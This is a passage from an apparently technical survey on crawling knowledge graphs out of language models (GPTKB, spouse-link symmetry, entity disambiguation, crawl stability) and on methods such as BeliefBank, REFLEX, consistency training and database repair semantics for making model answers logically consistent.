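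Errors in merging relations can make two correct answers contradict each other. Suppose the model outputs the triples (Apple, founder, Steve Jobs) and (Steve Jobs, founder of, Apple). If "founder" and "founder of" are merged into one relation, the second triple would mean that Apple founded Jobs. Ghosh and colleagues found that this kind of error made "founder" and "author" wrongly appear symmetric.

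### The missing husbands and wives

Marriage is symmetric, so every spouse link should have a matching link in the other direction. In the first GPTKB, only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse links had one, and only 6,000 of 61,000 "parent company" links had a matching "subsidiary" link. The 16% for GPT-4.1 is much better, but most marriages are still recorded from only one side.

These figures measure completeness, because under the open-world assumption a missing link does not count as a denial. A link can also be missing for reasons that have little to do with logic. The crawler never queries the model about people whose names first appear in the last layer. For everyone else, it requests facts in general, and the model may list ten others and omit the marriage. The reverse link may also exist under another spelling of the name. The reversal curse probably causes many of the remaining cases.

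To test whether reverse links were missing because the crawler hadn't asked for them, Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing partner in 100 spouse links with no reverse. It returned the expected name in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13%, and made up an answer in the rest. If those 100 links are typical, asking directly about every missing partner would have raised the share of links with a reverse from 16% to about 24%, so incomplete questioning explains only a small part of the missing links.

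Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric, which goes further than their test supports. They asked the model to recall a name, and it might fail to do that even if it understands that marriage works both ways. To test judgment, they could have told the model that Ann's spouse is Tom and asked who Tom's spouse is. Berglund and colleagues ran a test of that kind on much weaker models, using names and descriptions instead of spouses, and the models reversed the fact almost every time. Some of the expected answers in Ghosh and colleagues' test were probably also wrong, since about a quarter of the graph's triples could not be confirmed, and others may have been out of date because people remarry.

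Research on sibling links gives the auditors' reading a little support. Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025) describes work by a team led by Yuan He at Oxford, which found that models often prefer one order of names in a sentence such as "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona". Both names are in the sentence, so the asymmetry can't come only from a failure to recall one of them. But the underlying paper, *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), attributes it to how often each name occurs in the training text, and compares pairs in which one name occurs at least 100,000 times and the other at most 1,000 times. A failure to grasp symmetry would not obviously explain why a model's errors depend on how famous the two people are.

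The made-up answers matter more for consistency than the missing ones. If the graph says that Ann's spouse is Tom, but the model names Carol when asked for Tom's spouse, the two answers conflict unless Tom married twice. None of those 78 or so answers is in the graph, because the crawl let the model omit the marriage. Where the model lacks a fact, letting it choose what to list leaves a gap, while asking for that fact directly is likely to produce a contradiction. A crawler that asked for the missing facts would fill some gaps, but on these figures it would add nearly nine wrong or conflicting links for every correct one.

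### Telling entities apart during the crawl

Many of these artefacts arise because the early crawlers identify a thing by its name alone. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, gave each entity in GPTKB 2.0 an identifier and a one-sentence description. When a name comes up, the program retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names. A model uses their descriptions and the triple that the name came from to determine whether the name belongs to any of them. If it doesn't, GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity, and the program compares it with existing entities that have exactly the same name. The description also goes into the next question, to specify whether the model should list facts about Munich the city or *Munich* the film.

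This reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. It also separated about 132,000 entities that shared a name with another, including 309 law faculties called "Faculty of Law". The graph had 365 members of the Eurozone when it used names as identifiers and 30 with the new method. The true figure was 21, and the remaining surplus arose partly because the graph lists some governments separately from their countries. Nearly all of the original error came from using names as identifiers, so it is not evidence about what GPT-5.1 knows.

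The team checked samples of 100 decisions by hand. The program was right in 98% of cases when it merged mentions with the same name and 91% when it merged mentions with different names. All the same-name pairs it kept separate were different things.

One wrong merge treated two noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga, who lived about a century apart, as the same person. The elder married Francesco Maria I della Rovere, and the younger married Emperor Ferdinand II. The merged entry can therefore list two husbands from different centuries, even if the model was right about both marriages.

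The new method handles gaps differently. Hu and colleagues queried GPT-5.1 about roughly 1 million of the 1.6 million entities. The other 600,000 appear only as objects in triples about other entities, so any link that should start from them is missing.

Better bookkeeping also can't take all the credit for the rise in accuracy from about 75% to over 90%, because the model and the judging changed too. The judge of GPTKB 2.0 saw a description of each subject. In a companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report that the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80% when they withheld the descriptions. Part of that drop is legitimate, since nobody can check a fact about "John Martin" without knowing which John Martin is meant. But a language model wrote the descriptions, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they may bias the judge.

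### Whether a crawl ever ends

Researchers stopped all of the big crawls before they finished, so nobody knows how much larger the graphs would have become. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, studied the question with "miniGPTKBs", which are crawls confined to one topic. The topics were ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, a German stock index. They ran ten crawls per topic using GPT-4.1-mini, with English prompts and the temperature at zero. All 30 finished on their own within about three hours. Babylon yielded about 1,670 entities per run, the stock index 274 and the sitcom 163.

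The Babylon crawl did not always finish when the language or model was changed. Of ten languages, it finished in seven but was still running after 96 hours in Italian, German and French. The Italian run kept generating longer names for things it already had, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Among other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B finished in about an hour. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples when the researchers stopped it, compared with about 12,000 for GPT-4.1-mini, and most of the extra triples were invented. DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken, a small European model, also failed to finish. Teuken got stuck repeating syllables in the name of a Babylonian king.

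A crawl can end without finding everything the model knows, and running forever doesn't show that the model's knowledge is endless. But these runs give some idea of how deep a crawl has to go. The Babylon crawl took about 20 layers, and Giordano and Razniewski suggest that a general crawl should fully cover a topic about 20 layers after reaching it. GPTKB and GPTKB v1.5 stopped at ten layers. By that rule, neither went deep enough to cover a topic as broad as Babylon, which is another reason to treat missing links in them only as gaps.

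### How far repeated crawls agree

Even a single question gives unstable results when it is repeated. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. 52 of the replies contained about 21 triples each, and another 32 contained about 38 each. Within the first group, pairs of replies had an average overlap of 0.67.

Giordano and Razniewski compared whole crawls in two ways. One is the Jaccard similarity of the entity names:

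Jaccard similarity = names in both runs / names in at least one of the runs

The other is the percentage of names in one run that have a close match in meaning in the other, averaged over both directions. Two names match if their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. These are the results for Babylon:

| What differed between runs | Jaccard similarity | Matches in meaning |
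|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Starting entity | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature raised from 0 to 1 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model (only those that finished) | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language, after translation into English | 0.06 | 28.1% |

Agreement was higher on the narrower topics, at 0.41 and 61% for the sitcom and 0.51 and 69% for the stock index. It also rose with an entity's popularity. The Jaccard similarity was 0.22 for Babylonian entities with no Wikidata entry and 0.51 for the most popular quarter of those with one.

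Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the knowledge is consistent but that the model expresses it in different ways. The figures support this less than they seem to, because the two columns use different denominators. If two runs each contain 100 names and share 50, they contain 150 distinct names in total, so the Jaccard similarity is 50/150, or 0.33, even though half of each run's names appear in the other. As a share of each run's names, about 50% of the Babylon names matched exactly and 58% matched in meaning, so allowing for rewording added only about eight points. Most of the names without an exact match seem to have been absent from the other run under any wording.

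A manual check suggests the same. The researchers took 20 entities from one run that had no exact match in a second run. Five were in the second run under a slightly different name, so the 0.95 threshold probably misses some rewordings. Two were there but classified as plain text. Ten were missing because the entity that led to them was missing, and three because a linking relation was missing.

This chain of losses may explain why the temperature made no difference. Commercial models often vary a little even at a temperature of zero, and in a crawl one lost link removes everything that could be reached only through it. The seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a creature of Mesopotamian myth, appeared in two of the ten runs, and none appeared in the other eight. GPT-4.1-mini's knowledge of the bull is unlikely to have changed between runs, so an entity's absence from one crawl is poor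 evidence that the model doesn't know about it.

The starting entity had no noticeable effect either, which is reassuring because the choice of Vannevar Bush was arbitrary. Language had by far the largest effect, but the figure overstates it because automatic translation adds differences and the comparison includes the three runs that the researchers had to cut off. The number of entities still ranged from 412 in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian.

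The runs agreed less on triples than on entities. The ten standard runs on Babylon produced 53,320 different triples, but only 1,160 appeared in all ten, about a tenth of the number in a single run. This counts only exact matches, so a triple with any part worded differently counts as new.

### Keeping what several runs share

One remedy is to run the crawl three times and keep only what all three runs contain. Giordano and Razniewski did this with nine of the Babylon runs, in three groups of three. Matches in meaning between the resulting graphs rose from 58% to 75%.

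The gain in stability requires two extra crawls and removes more than half of the entities. The three graphs kept 689, 564 and 671 entities, compared with about 1,670 in a typical single run. The remaining material is likely to be better known, and runs agree more on such material anyway. Dropping the rest may remove some errors, but it also creates new gaps, such as when the three runs share only one side of a marriage.

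Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee truth. Zheng and colleagues found that models often repeat their mistakes, and filtering for agreement won't remove a mistake that appears in all three runs. It also won't remove a contradiction if the model gives the same two incompatible answers every time. For the graphs they released, Giordano and Razniewski used a looser rule and kept every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. That left 12,738 triples for Babylon, slightly more than an average single run contains.

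### Epistemic twins

The Dresden group now describes its goal as building epistemic twins, which are "large-scale symbolic approximations of LLMs in human-readable formats" (*Epistemic Twins*, 2026). Benchmarks test performance on tasks chosen in advance, and mechanistic interpretability traces outputs back to particular weights. According to the paper, these two usual ways of studying a model are both limited by what the experimenter thinks to look for. A twin would instead set out the factual knowledge or beliefs "inherent in the model" without fixing hypotheses beforehand, so that people could audit them on a large scale.

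The crawls support the claim about discovery. GPTKB found many triples about hobbies and artistic styles, for which Wikidata has no relations. Once the graph was built, a single database query could show how rarely spouse links run in both directions, across far more marriages than any benchmark covers.

The claim that the method uses no hypotheses is harder to accept, because the prompt contains several. One is that knowledge comes as triples about named things. The prompt also includes the numbers 10 and 50 as a guide to how many triples there should be. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities had 10 triples, 66,000 had 50, and most of the rest were close to one of those numbers. The length of an entry evidently reflects the instructions as well as the model's knowledge.

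"Inherent in the model" is also too strong a description of any single crawl. If two crawls of the same model with the same settings share only about half their entity names, each is one sample from many possible graphs. The totals are steadier, with the number of Babylonian entities typically varying by about 12% around the average. A crawl is therefore more reliable for estimating roughly how much a model will say about a topic than for determining whether it holds a particular belief.

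But even totals can mislead, because the gaps aren't random. In the first GPTKB, 15,000 triples list a person's gender as female and 8,000 as male, but when Hu and colleagues classified people by first name, 47% were male and 37% female. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o-mini mentions gender more often for women than for men.

The stability study also didn't test whether the triples were true or whether they changed when the prompt was reworded, and a twin would need to pass both tests. Both are stated limits of the study, but the second is serious because rewording a question about a single fact often changes the answer. A crawl with a reworded prompt might match the original as well as a repeat does, or as badly as a crawl in another language. In the GPTKB 2.0 paper, Hu and colleagues call their graph both an epistemic twin and a "materialized approximation" of the model's beliefs,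 and the second description fits the evidence better.

A twin should also predict how the model will answer an ordinary question. The audit's 100 questions about missing spouses are a small test of this, limited to links that the graph lacked. In nearly four cases out of five, GPT-4.1 named somebody else, although the blank in the graph would suggest that it had no answer about the marriage.

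## Making a model's answers consistent

Researchers have tried both changing a model's answers after it gives them and training the model itself to be more consistent. If the model's knowledge is mostly coherent, a program that compares its answers should be able to correct the contradictions with little outside information. Otherwise, the corrected answers will depend mostly on information the program adds.

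### BeliefBank

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) added a memory to Macaw, a small question-answering model. Each belief in the memory is a sentence with a label (true or false) and a strength between 0 and 1, which comes from the model's confidence in its answer. Weighted rules link the sentences. For example, "if X is a dog, X has a tail" might have a weight of 0.8.

A weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) solver then searches for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty. Reversing one of the model's answers adds a penalty equal to the strength of that answer, and breaking a rule adds the rule's weight. Another setting balances the two kinds of penalty.

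An invented example with unbreakable rules shows how this works. Suppose a model holds that a poodle is a dog (strength 0.9), that it is a bird (0.6), and that it is not an animal (0.4). The rules are that nothing is both a dog and a bird, and that dogs are animals. The model's answers break both rules. Five sets of labels obey them:

| Dog? | Bird? | Animal? | Cost of the changes | Still allowed if birds are animals? |
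|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | 0.9 | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | Yes |
| No | No | No | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.9 | Yes |

The repair with the lowest penalty drops "dog", the model's strongest answer and the only correct one. The result is that a poodle is a bird and not an animal, which satisfies both rules. Adding the rule that birds are animals excludes that solution, and the repair with the lowest penalty is then the correct one, with a penalty of 1.0. The model's answers and their strengths are the same in both cases, so the extra rule alone determines whether the solver finds the correct repair.

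BeliefBank's real rules could be broken, which creates another kind of error. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules linked such traits to cats. Together, these rules outweighed the evidence that a rat is not a cat, and the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat".

The memory could also help with new questions. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its own earlier statement that a swallow is not a fish. The team added three stored beliefs to each question as feedback, choosing them either at random from those about the same animal or plant, or by using the rules to find the most relevant ones.

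The test used 2,612 rules, taken mostly from ConceptNet, and 12,525 sentences about 85 animals and plants. In these results, consistency is the share of applicable rules that the beliefs obey:

| Set-up | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw's raw answers | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| Feedback, random beliefs on the same subject | 77.8 | 72.3% |
| Feedback, relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
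| Solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0% |

On its own, Macaw accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but it also accepted many false ones, including "A poodle is a bathroom", and only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. Such a model lacks rules about which categories exclude each other, and the solver supplied them. Its gain of more than 16 points in F1 is therefore not good evidence that Macaw's knowledge was mostly sound. The team also labeled only some of the test sentences by hand and used the same rules to infer the other labels, so the gain partly reflects agreement with those rules.

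Random feedback is better evidence about Macaw itself, because everything it added to the prompt came from Macaw's own answers. It did not improve consistency, but it raised F1 by more than 8 points, so some of Macaw's errors probably came from failing to use information it could already produce.

### Rules from another model, or from the same one

Writing rules by hand is slow, and nobody has a complete list. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, estimated them with a second network, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, takes several candidate answers to each question and selects the combination with the highest score:

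score = product of p/(1 − p) for each chosen answer × product of (1 − q) for each broken relation

Here p is the language model's probability for an answer, and q is the second network's confidence in a relation between two answers. One of their examples is a model that ranks Tbilisi first as the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan. Suppose the model gives Tbilisi 80% for Georgia, and gives Tbilisi 50% and Kabul 40% for Afghanistan. The second network's confidence that the two Tbilisi answers conflict is 90%. Keeping both Tbilisi answers gives a score of 4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, while switching Afghanistan to Kabul gives 4 × 0.67 = 2.7. The solver therefore switches to Kabul, which it can do only because Kabul was among the model's candidates.

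The team tested ConCoRD on BeliefBank's questions and compared its estimated rules with the handmade ones:

| Model and measure | Raw answers | Estimated rules | Handmade rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-large, F1 | 83.1 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Macaw-large, consistency | 83.5% | 92.0% | 93.4% |
| Macaw-3B, F1 | 85.5 | 93.1 | 90.5 |
| Macaw-3B, consistency | 87.1% | 94.7% | 93.6% |

Macaw-large's raw scores are much higher here than in BeliefBank's test of the same model, so scores can be reliably compared only within each study. With handmade rules, Macaw-large was slightly more consistent but considerably less accurate than with estimated rules. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that discarding relations in which the second network had low confidence helped. That network may also have contributed knowledge about animals. The team also used questions with known answers to set how much weight ConCoRD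 gave each of the two networks, so the method did not rely on consistency alone.

REFLEX, the system that Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built two years after BeliefBank, gets its rules from the language model being repaired. For each possible answer to a question, it works as follows:

1. Ask the model for statements that would together imply the answer.
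2. Ask whether it believes each statement, and whether it believes the implication.
3. Repeat the process for the new statements, up to a fixed depth.
4. Add the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the pair should be true.
5. Run a MaxSAT solver on the resulting graph, which has more than 350 nodes for an average question.

In one example, the model accepted both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, and it was more confident about the spiders. The graph also contained its beliefs that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. The solver kept the belief about giraffes and rejected the one about spiders.

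On three sets of multiple-choice questions, consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, to about 96%. Accuracy hardly moved:

| Question set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

BeliefBank's solver had made its model more consistent and much more accurate. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but the most natural explanation is that BeliefBank's extra accuracy came largely from its outside rules. A model's own rules can be as wrong as its facts. REFLEX's model inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement. Of the 50 wrong answers that Kassner's team examined, about 30% lacked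 a rule needed for the right answer, and about 30% involved a false belief that the solver failed to correct.

Much of the inconsistency that REFLEX removed was simple. Removing the rules about negation lowered consistency on EntailmentBank's development questions from 96.1% to 90.4%, while removing the implications lowered it only to 93.8%. The cause may have been trouble with the word "not", as in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

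These language models are tiny and old, but newer ones also have inconsistencies to repair. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4-mini solved 98.9% of the logic problems in their original form but was consistent across all reformulations for only 60.3% of the problems. Passive sentences had little effect, while double negations and contrapositives ("if not q, then not p") caused the largest drops. The reasoning model o4-mini was consistent on 96.9% of the problems.

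Recent methods still use solvers and explicit rules. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks each new answer against the earlier ones and, if they clash, identifies a set of answers that can't all be true. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) asks a model about both a hypothesis and its negation, and uses the logical link between them to decide the answer. This improved both models tested, without any training, but a system's answers can fit that link and still be wrong.

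### Whether the repaired beliefs are the model's own

BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX all leave the language model unchanged, so Macaw will still give the same answer if asked directly whether a poodle is a bathroom. The repaired beliefs depend on Macaw's answers and on the rules, their weights and the balance between them, all of which someone else chose. In the poodle example, adding one rule reversed the result for all three statements. A repaired set may therefore reflect how the solver resolved conflicts rather than the model's knowledge.

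Kassner's group largely accepts this. Its papers attribute the repaired beliefs to the whole system, and the REFLEX paper makes no claim about how the language model reasons internally. The group argues that a visible layer of beliefs is still useful. REFLEX can show which statements determined the system's answer, whereas an explanation that a model writes out may have little to do with how it reached its conclusion.

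A person can also correct such a layer. In a small, brief trial, the BeliefBank team let someone fix all the false beliefs in the memory, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, F1 and consistency were each 2 points higher, not counting the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves. Neither paper tested whether people find the layers helpful.

The reply is convincing for someone who wants a dependable system and is willing to maintain the rules, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model learned. For that, the original answers and a record of every answer the solver changed matter more than the repaired set. The repaired set may be a fair summary of the model's beliefs if the solver changed only a few answers. If it changed many, as it must have with Macaw, which accepted so many false sentences, the rules account for a large part of the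 result.

### Putting the rules into the training

Training avoids part of this objection, because the model itself then gives the repaired answers. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT to agree with itself across paraphrases, and von Rad and colleagues did something similar across languages. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, extended the idea to logical rules. Their loss is small when the model's probabilities make a rule likely to hold:

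loss = −log P(rule holds)

Take the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Let p be the probability that the model accepts the first statement and q the probability that it accepts the second. If the two are treated as independent, the rule fails only when the first is true and the second is false, so:

P(rule holds) = 1 − p(1 − q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the rule holds with probability 0.28, and the loss is 1.27 (using natural logarithms). Training can reduce the loss to 0.09 by raising q to 0.9. Lowering p to 0.1 instead reduces it slightly further, to 0.08, but the model then answers that daffodils are not flowers. This is similar to the solver's choice about the poodle.

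Calanzone's team recognized that the loss could make a model less factual, so they added the known fact to the rule. The target becomes "a daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower, it is mortal". This holds only if "a daffodil is a flower" and "a daffodil is mortal" are both true, so the loss becomes −log(p × q), which is low only when the model assigns both statements a high probability.

A measure from Richardson and colleagues helps explain why the added fact matters so much. They rate a rule's informativeness as −log₂ of the share of possible answer combinations that satisfy it. Three of the four combinations satisfy a plain implication, which gives 0.4 bits. With the fact added, only one of the four does, which gives 2 bits. Ordinary next-word training is the extreme case in their framework because it requires every word in a text to be right, which almost no combination of random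 choices would satisfy.

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) tested the loss on BeliefBank's data. They trained Macaw-large on the rules and on facts about seven animals and plants, then tested it on 85 others. F1 rose from 81 to 96 and consistency from 83% to 99%, while ConCoRD reached an F1 of 91 and consistency of 91%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts gave an F1 of only 3, because about 90% of the facts were false and the model learned to reject nearly everything. Fine-tuning did about as well as the loss once both had three-quarters of the full set of training facts, so the rules were most useful when facts were scarce.

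A test on Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, shows more clearly what such a model learns. The team trained separate copies on the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, on implications with known facts, and on both together. All figures are percentages, and reverse implication means the contrapositive:

| Training | Facts (F1) | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication |
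|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 34 | 45 | 48 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 21 | 10 | 76 | 30 |
| Negation rule only | 22 | 48 | 14 | 68 |
| Implications only | 98 | 1 | 99 | 52 |
| Both | 75 | 82 | 76 | 82 |

The copy trained on implications became almost perfect at facts and implications, but 99% of the time it judged a statement and its negation to be both true or both false. It had probably learned to ignore "not". Training on negation alone cut consistency on implications from 45% to 14%. Llama 2 learned the rules it was trained on rather than a general tendency to avoid contradicting itself, since training on one rule did not help with the other. Training on both made it more consistent overall but less accurate than training on implications alone.

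Another approach is to train a model directly on the consequences of a statement. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) gives a model a statement, such as the invented claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom, has it generate further statements that follow from or contradict the first, and uses these for training. The aim is a model that is logically consistent and accepts whatever follows from its beliefs. Models handle facts better when they appear in the prompt, and the method takes advantage of this.

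### Consistency as a general goal of training

Standard training scores each answer separately, so a contradiction between two conversations never counts against the model. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that sets out a program for research, argue that this causes many familiar failures, including the reversal curse and the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes. They propose scoring groups of answers together:

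objective = ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency score

Their simplest consistency score is 0 when a group of answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't. The setting λ controls how much consistency counts. They see this as a shared description of many existing methods, and they expect that language models can often judge whether two answers agree even when the right answer isn't available.

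Their formula for factual consistency shows how hard it is to write such a score correctly. It requires a model to give opposite verdicts on any two statements that contradict each other. That works when one of the statements is known to be true, but contradictory statements can both be false. If Durand was born in Paris, for example, "Durand was born in Lyon" and "Durand was born in Marseille" are both false. Applied generally, the formula would penalize a model for correctly rejecting both.

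The paper raises several objections to its own proposal. A model might become so cautious that it avoids contradiction by saying nothing useful, which is why the formula keeps the ordinary objective. Consistency training might also make a model too rigid where context should matter. The paper also cites an experiment in which such training made models more likely to agree with users.

Rewarding agreement regardless of truth would also be a mistake, since models often repeat their errors. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) addresses cases where a model has learned a fact but gets it wrong partway through a long chain of reasoning because the surrounding text misleads it. Its training method rewards each step for agreeing with the model's other attempts at the same problem, with weights that depend on each attempt's outcome.

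### Evidence on transfer

Pres, Li and their coauthors hope that training models on some kinds of consistency will make them consistent in other ways too, much as training on some instructions taught models to follow instructions in general. The Llama 2 results count against this, though the model is from 2023 and the training was narrow. The same models did apply their training on implications to new subject matter, chains of statements from EntailmentBank. However, every statement in that set is true, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

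Experiments from 2026 mostly find transfer to new cases of the same kind. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate flips of 100 coins with different biases and, for half of the coins, to state how often they land heads. They then rewarded the model for stating probabilities that matched its own flips on 40 of the other 50 coins. On the remaining ten, the agreement between the bias it stated and the bias in its own flips (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as in a model given the correct figures for the other 90 coins. The result is impressive, but a new coin is much closer to the training material than a new relation would be.

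In a second experiment, Pres and colleagues made a model's stated rules for refusing requests agree with its behavior. They had to choose whether to change the rules or the behavior, because requiring the two to agree doesn't determine which is wrong. The same problem arises when a model gives conflicting answers about facts.

The training method also matters. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) is about models that judge whether something complies with a set of rules. In preliminary experiments, fine-tuning them on examples of consistent reasoning generalized poorly to new scenarios. The paper therefore used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its verdict on the whole set was consistent with the original model's separate verdicts on each rule. Because those separate verdicts came from a frozen copy, the model couldn't earn the reward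 by changing them.

The wording of the training text can strongly affect how well a model infers relations between people. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) fine-tuned models with up to 4 billion parameters on facts such as Dana's parent being Ines, then had them complete "Ines's child is". When the training sentences used what the paper calls next-state phrasing, the models got 1% of the implied facts right, barely better than guessing. With compositional phrasing, they got 45% of the inverse facts right and 73% of those that require combining two relations. The models saw both relations in training, so these results show transfer to new facts rather than to new relations.

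*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) comes closer to testing new relations. It tests whether a model trained on a new relation that builds on facts it already has can extend that relation to cases outside the training data. The model's ability to recall the underlying facts predicted success less well than how easily a linear method could read them from its activations before training. Two facts that a model recalls equally well may therefore differ in how much new knowledge it can build on them.

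## Whether inconsistent answers can form one knowledge graph

None of these methods removes every contradiction, so anyone who builds a knowledge graph from a model's answers has to decide what to do with the ones that remain. Leaving them in is not an option for a classical reasoner. Given Durand's two birthplaces, the single-valued rule and the statement that Lyon and Marseille are different places, it can prove that Durand was born on the Moon:

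1. Durand has only one city of birth, so Lyon and Marseille are the same place.
2. Therefore, either Lyon and Marseille are the same place or Durand was born on the Moon.
3. But Lyon and Marseille are different places, so the first half of that statement is false.
4. That leaves the second half, so Durand was born on the Moon.

In classical logic, a contradiction in the graph can be used to prove any statement. Nentidis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of remedy: fixing the graph and reasoning in a way that tolerates the conflict.

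### Repairs

The best-developed policy comes from database research. Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999), in *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, defined a consistent answer as one that holds in every possible repair of a database. Usually the rules stay fixed and a repair can only delete facts. The remaining facts must obey every rule, and restoring any deleted fact must break one. Wijsen, in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*, gives the example of a table that lists one supplier twice, with a status of 10 in one row and 15 in the other. Each repair deletes one of the rows. The supplier's status remains unknown, but it is lower than another supplier's 20 in both repairs, so that comparison is a consistent answer.

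Durand's birthplaces work the same way. Suppose the graph contains four triples:

- (Durand, city of birth, Lyon)
- (Durand, city of birth, Marseille)
- (Lyon, country, France)
- (Marseille, country, France)

There are two repairs. One keeps Lyon as the birthplace, the other keeps Marseille, and both keep the two facts about France. Bienvenu, in *Inconsistency Handling in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*, compares several ways of drawing answers from a set of repairs. Applied to Durand, four of them give these results:

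| An answer must | Born in Lyon | Born in France | Born in Lyon or Marseille | Equivalent to one consistent graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold in at least one repair | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hold in every repair | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Follow from the conclusions that all repairs share | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follow from the facts that all repairs share | No | No | No | Yes |

The policy in the top row accepts both Marseille and Lyon, so its answers can contradict one another. The policy in the bottom row deletes both birthplaces before drawing any conclusions, so nothing connects Durand with France. The policy in the third row draws conclusions within each repair first, which keeps the connection to France.

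Bienvenu considers the second policy arguably the most natural. Its answers can always be true together, but they can include "Durand was born in Lyon or Marseille", which no list of plain triples can express. The last two policies do produce a single graph, but they lose that statement. A consistent graph is therefore always available, and the main question is how much of the model's answers it leaves out.

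That depends partly on which questions the researcher asked. If the model had also answered "France" to a direct question about Durand's country of birth, that triple would be in both repairs and survive even the strictest policy. Overlapping questions will therefore make more of the same model's knowledge appear secure.

Some rule violations can be fixed by adding a fact. Suppose a graph lists Tom as Ann's spouse but has no link from Tom to Ann. Bourgaux (2025) explains in *Inconsistency-Tolerant Semantics Based on (Preferred) Repairs* that a rule can be used either to infer facts or to check them. If the rule that marriage is symmetric is used to infer facts, a program adds the missing link. If it is used as a check, the graph violates it, and Wijsen's definition allows two repairs: adding the missing link or deleting the existing one. Since 16% of spouse links in GPTKB v1.5 exist in both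 directions, deletion would remove the other 84%.

The number of repairs also grows quickly. Bienvenu's example of nine facts about a university has 12 repairs, and a graph that gives two birthplaces to each of 1,000 people has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, too many for any program to list. For some questions, checking whether an answer holds in every repair is coNP-complete even if all the rules are of the single-valued kind, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Bienvenu describes a system called CQAPri that first applies the policies that take less computation, then runs a solver only on the answers those policies don't settle. It then sorts the answers into three grades. "Lyon is in France" would be almost sure, "Durand was born in France" would be likely, and "Durand was born in Lyon" would be only possible. This seems a sensible format for a graph extracted from a language model, because it shows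 which entries depend on a conflict.

### Weighted triples

So far, Lyon and Marseille have counted equally, even if the model gives one far more often. Bourgaux describes preferred repairs, which use weights or priorities to choose between the two answers. The MaxSAT solvers that repaired Macaw's answers worked similarly.

The Tbilisi example shows that the choice of principle can change which repair is preferred. The model gave Tbilisi 80% as the capital of Georgia and 50% as the capital of Afghanistan, with Kabul at 40%. A country has one capital and a city is the capital of at most one country, so there are two repairs. One contains Georgia–Tbilisi and Afghanistan–Kabul, and the other contains only Afghanistan–Tbilisi. Counting facts favors the first by two to one, and adding up confidence favors it by 1.2 to 0.5. But giving Afghanistan–Tbilisi priority over the two facts it conflicts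 with makes the second the preferred repair. Wijsen proves the abstract version of this with three rows of a table.

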